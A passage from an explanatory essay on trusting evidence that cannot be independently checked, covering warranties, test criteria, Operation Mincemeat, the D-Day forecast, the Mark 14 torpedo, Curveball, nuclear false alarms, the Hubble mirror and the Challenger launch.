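A full warranty on the item would pay the buyer 10 if it proved defective, turning a loss of 9 into a gain of 1, so the buyer could commit without a test. A supplier that knows the item is sound can offer this warranty at no cost, but one that knows it is defective would lose 10. Assuming that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, Grossman shows that buyers should distrust anything less than a full warranty, because a seller would prefer to offer less only if that left the buyer worse off.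 He is surprised that warranties aren't more common, and notes that he can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sells burglar alarms.

A warranty is worth no more than the supplier can pay. If the supplier promises to pay 10 but has assets of only 2, the buyer still loses 7 on a defective item, and should not go ahead if the chance of a defect is 20%. The supplier also has less reason to check for defects. Suppose it could find out whether the item is defective for 0.5. If it had to pay the full 10, checking could save it up to 0.2 × 10 = 2, well above the cost. With only 2 to lose, it saves at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it doesn't check. The more the possible harm exceeds the supplier's assets, the less the supplier's precautions reflect that harm.

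A small penalty can still deter a deliberate lie. If the supplier earns 0.5 from a sale, any certain penalty above 0.5 is enough to stop it knowingly selling a defective item. But penalties that arrive years later are rarely certain. If the truth emerges only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 5. By the time it does emerge, the company may have closed, and the managers who made the decision may have left with their bonuses. A company close to bankruptcy also has little to lose.

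A contract clause about damages gives a supplier no reason to be careful about a disaster that would leave nobody to collect them. For example, a contractor whose faulty warning system starts a nuclear war will not face a lawsuit afterwards. A bond, which the supplier pays to a third party before the sale, solves the problem of a supplier that disappears. It doesn't help when the loss is larger than any bond the supplier could raise, or when the disaster also destroys the courts and the buyer. Insurance can make more money available, and an insurer with a lot at stake has a reason to examine the supplier. But if the insurer charges careful and careless suppliers the same premium, the supplier again has little reason to take care.

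### Choosing the test and the pass mark

The simplest protection is for the buyer to choose the test. The original test is worse than the supplier's at passing sound items, but it is worth 0.58 to the buyer, while the supplier's is worth 0. But the buyer needs enough expertise to choose well, and the supplier usually knows more about where the defects might be. If the supplier also knows exactly what the buyer will examine, it can fix those parts and neglect the rest. Choosing from several tests at random, after the supplier has delivered the item, helps prevent this.

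Even when the supplier designs the test, the buyer can gain by first announcing the highest risk of a defect they will accept. If the buyer will refuse any item with more than a 1% chance of being defective after a pass, the supplier's best response is a test that passes only about 4% of defective items. The supplier still sells 808 of every thousand items, which is far better than selling none, and the buyer's expected value rises from 0 to 0.73.

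But the buyer will be tempted to break this promise. If the supplier delivers a test that leaves a 5% chance of a defect, committing after a pass is worth +0.5 to the buyer, and refusing is worth 0. The stricter standard helps only by influencing how the supplier designs the test, and that design is now finished. A supplier that expects the buyer to give in will ignore the announcement and go back to passing 44% of defective items. So the buyer has to make the promise hard to break, perhaps by writing it into law or by giving the decision to someone who gains nothing from the sale.

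Fixing the criteria in advance also protects people from their own wishful thinking. Suppose a team measures an item in five ways, and a defective item has an independent 10% chance of passing on each measure. If the team decides which measure counts before seeing the results, the chance of a false pass is 10%. If it decides afterwards and picks one that the item passed, the chance is 41%. This can happen without dishonesty, because there is usually some argument for preferring the measure that gave the result the team wanted.

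These promises are hard to keep partly because there are sometimes good reasons to change the criteria. A team may discover halfway through that a measure was faulty, and it would be foolish to keep using it. But a team under pressure to commit will look harder for faults in a test that the item failed than in one that it passed. The temptation is particularly strong when the same organisation runs the test, sets the threshold and profits from a pass, as with AI developers that evaluate their own models and revise their own thresholds. A reasonable compromise is to agree beforehand who may change the criteria and on what grounds, and to have that person decide without seeing the results.

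### When the supplier is an enemy

In war, the two sides' interests are directly opposed, so neither should believe what the other tells it. A deceiver therefore has to make the evidence look like something the enemy was never supposed to see. British intelligence did this in Operation Mincemeat in 1943, when the Allies were about to invade Sicily and wanted Germany to defend other places.

Intelligence officers dressed the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless man who had died in London, as a Royal Marines officer they named Major William Martin. They attached a briefcase containing letters between senior commanders. One implied that the Allies would land in Greece and at a second place in the western Mediterranean, with Sicily as a decoy. A joke about sardines in another letter hinted that the second place was Sardinia. On 30 April, a British submarine left the body in the sea off Huelva,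 in southern Spain, where a German agent had good contacts among local officials. Spain was officially neutral, but its authorities let the Germans copy the letters before returning them.

The letter called Sicily a decoy, which protected its story against genuine evidence. If German intelligence noticed preparations for an attack on Sicily, it could take them as part of the bluff.

The Germans did not simply accept the letters, but the British had prepared for their checks:

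- The major's pockets held love letters, a photograph of his fiancée, ticket stubs and a bank's complaint about his overdraft. They agreed with one another because the same team had assembled them.
- A Spanish post-mortem concluded that he had drowned. The doctor did not work for the British, but they had chosen the body, after a leading pathologist advised them that a Spanish examination was unlikely to reveal the real cause of death.
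- British diplomats in Spain urgently asked for the briefcase, as they would have done if the letters were real.
- *The Times* printed Major Martin's name in a list of casualties, because the British had put it there in case anyone looked.
- Germany had agents in Britain whom it could ask, but MI5, the British security service, controlled them.

Each check was likely to give the same answer whether or not the major was real, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. An independent check would have needed a source the British could not influence. Aerial photographs of Allied ports might have worked, although the British were also using dummy forces in the eastern Mediterranean to suggest an attack on Greece.

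German army intelligence judged the letters genuine, and Germany sent an armoured division from France to Greece. The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July. Historians disagree about how much the letters contributed, since Hitler already feared an attack in the Balkans, which probably made the story easier to believe. The British could check independently whether their deception had worked. They were decoding German military messages and learned from them that the Germans had believed the story.

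## What happened when armed forces acted on evidence they could not check?

### The D-Day forecast

Eleven months after the landings in Sicily, the Allies were ready to invade Normandy, and the decision depended on a weather forecast. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Supreme Allied Commander, wanted a low tide soon after dawn, so that landing craft could avoid the German obstacles on the beaches, and moonlight for the paratroopers the night before. In early June 1944, only the 5th, 6th and 7th had both. The next usable tides were around 19 June, when there would be no moon. Eisenhower planned to land on 5 June.

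Forecasters could recheck their observations, but nobody could check where the storms over the Atlantic would go next. Maureen Flavin, who took weather readings at Blacksod on the west coast of Ireland, recalled that after she reported falling pressure, a caller from England asked her to check and repeat her figures. The figures were right.

Fleming's *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day* describes six meteorologists in three teams, one American and two British. They conferred by telephone with Group Captain James Stagg, who had to combine their views into a single forecast for Eisenhower. The Americans, including Irving Krick, compared the current weather map with similar past maps. According to *The Weather Forecast That Saved D-Day*, the Americans expected high pressure to deflect the approaching storm and leave clear skies over the Channel on 5 June, while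 the British expected the storm to arrive.

All three teams relied on much the same observations, so agreement among them would have been weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts. But they used different methods, and their disagreement at least showed that fine weather on 5 June was far from certain.

*D-Day Analyses*, from the European weather-forecasting centre ECMWF, reports that on the evening of 3 June Stagg's team forecast bad weather for the 5th, and confirmed the forecast early the next morning. Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day, and ships already at sea turned back. The delay made the troops more seasick and gave the Germans another day to spot the fleet. But the tide would still be usable, and the forecasters gained a day of new observations. Fleming thinks landing on 5 June would have been a disaster.

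The next decision was harder. On the evening of 4 June, Stagg reported that the weather would improve briefly on the 6th. The Met Office's *D-Day* describes the conditions he forecast as "marginal but sufficient". Another postponement would probably have delayed the landing by two weeks, because ships that turned back a second time would have had to refuel and would have missed the tide on the 7th. Meanwhile, thousands of men who now knew their destination would have had to keep it secret. Waiting would also only have replaced one uncertain forecast with another, for a different day. Eisenhower decided to go, and confirmed the decision early on 5 June.

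On 5 June 1944, Eisenhower wrote a statement to release if the Normandy landings failed, and misdated it 5 July. In it he announced that he had withdrawn the troops, took any blame himself, and said that his decision had been "based upon the best information available", which is a fair standard for judging him.

Thick cloud on 6 June caused bombs and paratroopers to land miles off target, and rough seas capsized landing craft, although the sky had cleared by noon. The Swedish meteorologist Anders Persson studied transcripts of the forecasters' telephone calls and concluded in 2020 that their forecast was right for the wrong reason. They had expected the storm to move away to the north-east. According to an essay on longform.social, it instead weakened and moved south-east, and Krick had correctly expected a change that would push it south.

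Eisenhower was therefore luckier than he knew. His decision was still good, because he could use only the reasoning available at the time. But the forecast succeeded by accident, so it is poor evidence for the method behind it.

The forecasters disagreed about who deserved the credit. Thompson reports in *How the success of D-Day hinged on a weather forecast* that Krick claimed it for the Americans after the war, while Stagg criticised their work and credited the team of Sverre Petterssen, a Norwegian working with the Met Office. Petterssen preferred to share it among everyone. Historians are also reconsidering whether the German forecast failed. Fleming calls it a failure, but Thompson writes that German commanders either ignored it or thought the Allies wouldn't risk such weather. According to the American Meteorological Society's description of the research, Persson also questions whether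 German meteorologists missed the break in the weather.

On 19 June, a severe storm struck the Channel. Stagg pointed out in a memo to Eisenhower that a later landing would have met the Channel's worst weather in two decades, and Eisenhower wrote on the memo, "I thank the Gods of War we went when we did." Nobody could have predicted the storm on 5 June, so it does not prove that he was right to go, though people often cite it as proof. The case for going depended on the tides, the need for secrecy, and a forecast that was just good enough.

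### The Mark 14 torpedo

Unlike Eisenhower, who could not test the weather in advance, the United States Navy could have tested its torpedoes at almost any time in the fifteen years before the war. Its submarines entered the war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, which carried a secret exploder called the Mark 6. The exploder was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and detonate the torpedo beneath the keel, where the hull had little protection. It also had a contact trigger in case the torpedo hit the ship's side.

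WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo* describes the only live firings of the magnetic exploder before the war. On 26 May 1926, off Newport, Rhode Island, the Navy fired two torpedoes fitted with early versions of the exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding, and the other blew the submarine in two. With one failure in two attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 99%, so the Navy learned almost nothing about how reliable the exploder was. A ship's magnetic field also varies with latitude, so even a thorough trial off Rhode Island might not have predicted how the exploder would behave in the South Pacific.

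Live tests were rare largely because each torpedo cost about $10,000. Crews practised with heads full of water, which let them recover the torpedo but did not test whether a real warhead would explode.

The Mark 14 torpedo had three separate faults. It ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic exploder often fired too early or not at all, and its contact trigger tended to jam in a direct hit. When a torpedo passed under a ship without exploding, the crew couldn't tell whether it had run too deep or its magnetic exploder had failed, and the contact trigger went untested because nothing had struck it. The Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners and their supporters, says the magnetic exploder's failure hid both of the other faults and prolonged the search for solutions.

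Fixing one fault may also have seemed to achieve little. If each of the three faults independently spoiled half of all shots, only one torpedo in eight would work. Fixing one fault would double this to one in four, but a captain would still see most of his attacks fail.

#### The net

When submarine captains complained about the torpedo, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for it, tended to blame the crews. This was plausible at first, because crews do miss, and a captain who has missed has a reason to blame his weapon. But the Bureau already had a warning, since it had acknowledged on 5 January 1942 that the older Mark 10 torpedo ran four feet deeper than its setting.

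Newport's own measurements were not much help. By most accounts, its depth recorder had the same kind of pressure error as the torpedo's depth control, so both indicated the same wrong depth.

Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, checked the torpedoes' depth independently. On 20 June 1942, his men hung a fishing net in a bay near Albany and fired several Mark 14 torpedoes into it from 850 yards. The holes showed that the torpedoes ran 10 to 11 feet too deep. Lockwood had not asked for the Bureau's approval, and the Naval Submarine League says this put his career at risk. The Bureau objected that he had not balanced the torpedoes correctly, so he repeated the test. The Bureau accepted the result in August.

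#### The cliff

The Navy took another year to order the magnetic exploder disabled. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, records that many captains left port with it switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once they were out of sight of land. This may have helped them sink ships, but it probably also made the Navy's records of the exploder's performance less reliable. NavWeaps dates the official order to disable it to June 1943, while Defense Media Network puts Lockwood's order in July.

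With the magnetic exploder off, crews depended on the contact trigger, and its fault became much easier to see. In July 1943, under nearly perfect conditions, the submarine *Tinosa* fired eleven torpedoes that failed to explode. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines from Pearl Harbor, had live torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii and a dud recovered for examination. His staff also dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plates. About seven in ten triggers failed when they struck squarely, but far fewer failed at an angle, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. Until the Navy fixed the trigger in September, captains could improve their chances by aiming for a glancing hit.

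Historians disagree about how to divide the blame among the Bureau, the factory at Newport and the small budgets of the 1920s and 1930s. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* argues that the written record of the war misrepresents parts of the story. But the Navy clearly could have tested its torpedoes. It needed a net, a cliff and a few dozen torpedoes, and the submarines could keep patrolling during the tests. Crews were already wasting far more torpedoes in attacks on the enemy than the tests would have used, so the shortage of torpedoes in 1942 is a weak argument against testing, though it is the best one.

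### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American officials claimed that the country was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. Their main source, known to American intelligence as "Curveball", was Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He claimed to have worked on the laboratories.

German intelligence controlled access to Curveball. It passed summaries of what he said to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's spy agency, which circulated them to other analysts. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* counts almost 100 such reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA had no access to him before the war. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, only one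 American official had ever seen him, and that official had doubts. When a CIA manager asked about the material, the Germans refused to vouch for it or share the original transcripts.

A hundred reports from one man can reveal whether he contradicts himself, but if he is making the story up, more reports only add detail. An enemy planted the false evidence in Operation Mincemeat, but a false report can also come from a source with no enemy behind him. The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns* quotes the later American inquiry's finding that Curveball had no connection with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. He did want to stay in Germany, which gave him a reason to seem valuable.

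#### Corroboration that added little

In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that several sources had said Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. One was a defector whom the Iraqi National Congress had introduced to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build the laboratories to evade inspectors. Intelligence officers had judged him a fabricator in 2002, and the DIA had issued a warning about him, but his report stayed in circulation and Powell used it.

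Engineering drawings seemed to support the story too. The CIA's deputy director wrote that an independent laboratory had found that the processes Curveball described were workable. An analysis by Milton Leitenberg, which the Federation of American Scientists published, suggests that this assessment consisted of drawings, and that nobody appears to have built even a mock-up. A chemical engineer could probably invent a workable design, so the check was likely to give the same answer whether or not the trucks existed. It should have changed the odds of their existence very little.

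British intelligence also believed the laboratories existed, but it relied on reports from the same man, so its agreement with Washington was only partly independent confirmation.

Some better evidence went against Curveball's account. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building at a site near Baghdad, but satellite images showed a wall blocking the way. Analysts suggested that the wall might be temporary or part of an Iraqi deception. That is possible, but if both a wall and an open road can be taken to support the story, the images can't count against it. United Nations inspectors visited the site in February 2003, found the wall, and detected no trace of biological weapons.

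#### What the inquiries found

The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, noted in its 2005 report that postwar investigators had found no mobile biological weapons facilities and no stocks of biological agents. American troops had found two trailers in 2003 that the CIA and DIA at first identified as laboratories, but the investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for filling weather balloons with hydrogen.

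The commission called Curveball a fabricator and criticised the DIA for not trying to validate what he said. It also found that signs of trouble had emerged before October 2002, when American agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. In the late 1990s, the agencies had said that Iraq *could* have biological weapons. In the 2002 estimate they said that it *had* them, and the laboratories were an important reason for the change. In 2011, Curveball admitted to *The Guardian* that he had lied.

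In Britain, the Butler Review had reached a similar conclusion in 2004. Britain had received reports from an allied intelligence service that Iraq was producing biological agents. The review found these reports "seriously flawed" and said they no longer supported the claim that Iraq had recently made stocks of the agents. It found no evidence that officials had deliberately distorted the intelligence.

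Analysts in 2002 had good reason to suspect that the laboratories existed, but not to be nearly certain. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995, and putting another on trucks would have been a sensible way to hide it. But the CIA had never met the main witness, and his own handlers would not vouch for him. Someone who had heard this would have given his story much less weight.

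Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, said he had warned senior officials about these doubts before Powell's speech. George Tenet, the agency's director, denied receiving the warning.

Even if nobody could question Curveball, there was time to look for other evidence. Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and were asking for months more. Keeping a large army waiting in the desert as summer approached would have been expensive, but the United States and its allies had set the timetable themselves. A better estimate might not have delayed the war, however. Paul Pillar, who had been responsible for American intelligence analysis on the Middle East, later argued that the Bush administration had decided on war for other reasons and used the intelligence to justify it. If he is right, giving the inspectors more time would have had little chance of changing the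 decision.

### The nuclear false alarms

Decision-makers had months to consider their evidence before the Iraq war, but they would have only minutes after a warning of nuclear attack. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine can arrive much sooner. Leaders who wait for the first explosion may lose many of their own missiles and perhaps their ability to give orders. But if they launch because of a false alarm, they start a nuclear war, and they can't call the missiles back.

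The American warning system uses two kinds of sensor because, although both can fail, they should rarely fail for the same reason. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two United States senators, describes how satellites first detect the heat of a missile's engine and radar then tracks the missile. A reflection that registers as heat on a satellite is unlikely to register as a missile on radar.

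#### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber and missile forces. Missile crews prepared to launch. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

The picture looked convincing because it was a simulation of an attack. Several command posts saw the same picture because their data came from the same NORAD computer, so checking more screens could not have exposed the error. Checking the warning sensors could have, because the simulation had never passed through them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the common explanation that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake.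 The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Test software had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

Accounts differ on how close the alarm came to causing a war. Forden, Podvig and Postol write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that American leaders discovered the mistake only when they looked at the raw satellite data, before deciding whether to retaliate. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, six minutes passed before satellite data failed to confirm the attack.

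The most famous story about the alarm may be about a different false alarm. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that somebody woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates connected the call with the exercise tapes, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, dates it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Hart and Goldwater say that the June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits a call at three.

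The faulty chip was easier to catch than the simulation, which was designed to look realistic. The chip randomly replaced zeros with twos in messages about how many missiles were coming, so different command posts saw different attacks, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern. Officers could tell within minutes that something was wrong.

#### Why disbelief was the better bet

False alarms were common. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980. None involved an attack. Only four alarms in those eighteen months were serious enough to bring in more senior officials.

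If serious false alarms happen three times a year and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1%, we would expect 300 serious false alarms and one real attack in a century. The chance that a given alarm is real is then about 1 in 300. If the other sensors show nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 6,000, even if those sensors would miss a real mass attack one time in twenty.

These numbers are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. Launching on a false alarm could kill hundreds of millions of people. Waiting during a real attack could mean losing many land-based missiles, but American submarines at sea could still retaliate. Because the losses are so unequal, launching would make sense only if the evidence of an attack were overwhelming, and a display that conflicted with the sensor data fell far short of that.

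Officers could also prepare without committing. Bomber crews started their engines and later shut them down. These precautions gave officers more time and had few drawbacks, although the other side might have seen them and raised its own alert. When reporters asked whether this could start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official would not rule it out.

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter that other false alerts might occur but that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable action. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He pointed out that the same false alarm could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In the calculation above, if a crisis raised the yearly chance of attack to 30%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 1 in 11 before anyone checked the other sensors. Frightened people would also be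 most likely to misread those sensors during a crisis.

Some of the danger was also avoidable. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer on which to test software, but the request failed for lack of funds. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the agency that audits the American government, concluded that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable. By then, NORAD had built a separate testing centre. As with the torpedoes, action years earlier could have removed the need for a check that nobody could do during the emergency.

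#### 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from a new Soviet satellite system. An alarm reported that the United States had launched a missile, and four more alarms followed. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

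Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He later said this was mainly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected an American first strike to involve far more. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground-based radar showed nothing unusual.

The small number of missiles was good but not conclusive evidence against an attack. Soviet leaders also feared a small, sudden strike on their command centres, and a few missiles might have been the start of something larger. Radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection meant almost nothing in the first few minutes. It became strong evidence against an attack only once the missiles should have come into view. By then, Soviet leaders would have had perhaps 15 minutes left instead of the 30 that the satellites were supposed to give them, so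 waiting for this independent check meant losing most of the benefit of the early warning.

The five launch reports were no stronger evidence than one, because they shared a cause. Forden and colleagues think the satellite was detecting sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Its designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce ordinary reflections, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches. Forden and colleagues inferred this from the positions of the sun and the satellite, but it fits the timing well.

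Petrov did not have the authority to launch anything, though some popular accounts say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Forden and colleagues think the system may already have passed it on automatically, since Petrov recalled his superiors calling to ask for more information, and they say it is unclear who could have ordered a launch at the time. Petrov's judgement may still have mattered a great deal, because his job was to tell his superiors whether to believe the alarm.

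Petrov believed that investigators tried to blame him to avoid admitting that the system had gone into service too soon. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight could not blind the system from both angles at once.

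## What happened when industrial projects went ahead on faulty or misread test data?

The Soviet Union arranged a second view of the American missile fields after the first had misled it. The company that polished the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror had two extra checks of its work while it could still correct the mirror, but it explained away the results of both.

### The Hubble mirror

Perkin-Elmer finished polishing the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror, which is 2.4 metres across, in April 1981. NASA launched the telescope on 24 April 1990 and announced two months later that it could not focus properly. It should have focused 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but that share of the light spread over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the fault to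 the main mirror, which was too flat towards its edge. The error was ten times the specified tolerance.

#### How the test worked

A mirror shaped like part of a sphere is easy to test. Light from the centre of the sphere hits the surface squarely everywhere and comes straight back. When the tester combines the returning light with a reference beam, they form a pattern of stripes that are straight except where the surface is wrong. But a good telescope mirror has to depart slightly from a sphere, so the stripes would bend even if the mirror were perfect.

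Opticians solve this with a null corrector, a device that sits between the light source and the mirror. It distorts the light by exactly the amount that a perfect mirror would undo. The optician looks at the stripes, polishes away the high spots and repeats until the stripes are straight.

Straight stripes show that the mirror matches the null corrector, so the mirror is right only if the null corrector is right too. Perkin-Elmer's reflective null corrector consisted of two small mirrors and a lens, whose spacing had to be correct to a hundredth of a millimetre, but the lens was 1.3 mm too far from one of the mirrors. The finished big mirror matched the faulty corrector to within 0.014 wavelengths of red laser light, while its true error was about 0.4 wavelengths. Repeating the test could not have helped, for the same reason that passes from one doubtful instrument can never raise the odds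 by more than 1/*f*. This case was even worse, because the opticians had polished the mirror until it passed.

The investigators could not find records of how the lens came to be in the wrong place, but they reproduced the likely mistake in the laboratory. Technicians set the spacing with a metal rod of known length, locating the end of the rod by bouncing light off it. A cap with a small hole covered that end, and some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away beside the hole. The light apparently bounced off the bare patch instead of the rod. The adjusting screws could not move the lens as far as the resulting measurement required, so the technicians put in spacers. NASA's investigators thought someone should have asked why the spacers were needed.

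#### The readings that Perkin-Elmer discounted

Before each test of the mirror, Perkin-Elmer aligned its equipment using an inverse null corrector, which imitates the reflection from a perfect mirror. The interference stripes in this check should have been straight, but they were curved, and the company blamed the inverse null corrector. It also measured the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror with an older type of null corrector, made only of lenses. This measurement showed the error too, but the company dismissed it because the device was less precise.

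Engineers called the reflective null corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified", but nobody had defined these terms, and the investigators found no record of any certification. They analysed the uncertified devices and found that the inverse null corrector was accurate to 0.14 wavelengths and the lens-only one to 0.02. Both could easily have revealed an error of 0.4 wavelengths.

Perkin-Elmer should not have explained away each disagreement with the reflective null corrector separately, even though it may have seemed reasonable to trust the best instrument over a worse one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there was a 2% chance that the reflective null corrector was badly assembled, and a 10% chance that each of the other two instruments had a flaw that would produce the same curved stripes. If only one of them had disagreed with the reflective null corrector, the chance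 that the reflective one was at fault would have been about 17%. With both disagreeing, and their flaws independent, it would have been about 67%.

#### Why there was no other accepted check

Perkin-Elmer believed only the reflective null corrector was precise enough to verify the mirror, and planned to ensure the corrector's accuracy by measuring its parts. NASA accepted this plan. The designers had intended anyone to be able to recheck the corrector's spacings at any time, but the company had made the measuring rod longer and in one piece, so it no longer fitted into the assembled device.

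A full test of the assembled Hubble telescope would have cost about as much as the telescope's optics, because it could have required two more mirrors at least as large as Hubble's. A much cheaper, less accurate test would have missed small errors but caught a large one. The people involved thought such a test would be pointless. An advisory group suggested tests of this kind late in the project, but nobody acted on them. Eastman Kodak had also made a backup mirror for NASA using completely different instruments, and either the mirror or the instruments could have served as an independent check.

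Rodney, who was NASA's head of safety and sat on the investigating board, writes in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* that outside optical consultants thought comparing the null correctors would have revealed discrepancies "too large to ignore". Rodney adds that the formal system for reporting defects covered the telescope but not the equipment used to test it. A defect report on the curved stripes would have forced both the company and NASA to look at them.

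The decisive information therefore existed about eight years before launch, the commitment point. Until then, NASA could have had the mirror repolished or used the backup, though either would have become more expensive as the telescope came together. The board admitted that its judgements benefited from hindsight. In 1981 the project was far over budget and in danger of cancellation, and managers had other serious technical problems. But hindsight does not account for everything, because some of Perkin-Elmer's technical staff were deeply worried about the readings at the time, although their concerns were not passed on outside their division.

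#### The repair

Nobody could replace Hubble's flawed mirror in orbit, but astronauts could correct for the flaw. NASA had designed the telescope so that they could visit it by space shuttle and change its instruments every three to five years. In December 1993, astronauts installed a new main camera with a correction built into its optics. They also installed a set of small mirrors called COSTAR, which corrected the light for three other instruments. To make room for COSTAR, they had to remove an instrument that measured the brightness of stars.

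The correction worked because the error was systematic. The mirror was very smooth and matched the wrong shape set by the faulty null corrector almost exactly, so engineers could design optics with the opposite error. Random roughness of the same size would have been much harder to cancel. The null corrector was still in place at the top of its test tower, and the investigators had banned any test that might disturb it because engineers needed its measurements for the repair. The repair restored most of what NASA had planned for Hubble, but astronomers had lost three and a half years of sharp images.

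### The Challenger launch

Hubble was waiting for a shuttle to carry it when NASA lost *Challenger*. A shuttle took off using two solid-fuel boosters that nobody could shut off once they were lit, so ignition was irreversible. Each booster was made of several segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against the hot gas inside. At ignition, the pressure bent the joints open slightly, and the O-rings had to follow the moving metal within a fraction of a second to keep the joints sealed.

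Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to spring back. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, compared using a cold O-ring to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 31°F (about −1°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

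#### The missing flights

The discussion relied partly on the flight record. In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints two graphs from *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The first shows the data the participants considered, which covered only the seven flights on which heat had damaged the O-rings in these joints. The coldest of the seven had the most damage, but the warmest, at 75°F, had the second most, so there was no obvious trend.

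The second graph adds the flights without damage. People had left these out because they thought that a flight with no damage contained no information about the effect of temperature. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster, gave these figures for the full record:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage |
|---|---|---|
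| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

All 17 of the undamaged flights were warm, and leaving them out concealed the pattern. Judging whether ice is dangerous to drivers similarly requires knowing how many cars drove safely on icy and dry roads, as well as how many crashed. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide cold flights from warm ones after seeing the results.

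The incomplete graph seemed to show no trend largely because of one flight, at 75°F, which had two damaged rings. Cherry wonders whether people would have reached the right answer even from that graph if only one ring had been damaged.

The engineers also had evidence from laboratory tests. In 1985, Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as a joint would. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, countered with two tests in which a full-size ring had sealed at 30°F. Those tests used a special fixture instead of a real joint.

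#### Who had to prove what that night

NASA's managers objected strongly to Thiokol's recommendation. One said he was "appalled", and Mulloy complained that the company was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. The Presidential Commission heard that a senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol then recommended launching.

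Lund testified that NASA had always made the company prove that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not. Boisjoly remembered the meeting the same way. When NASA asked him to put numbers on his concern, he said he had none.

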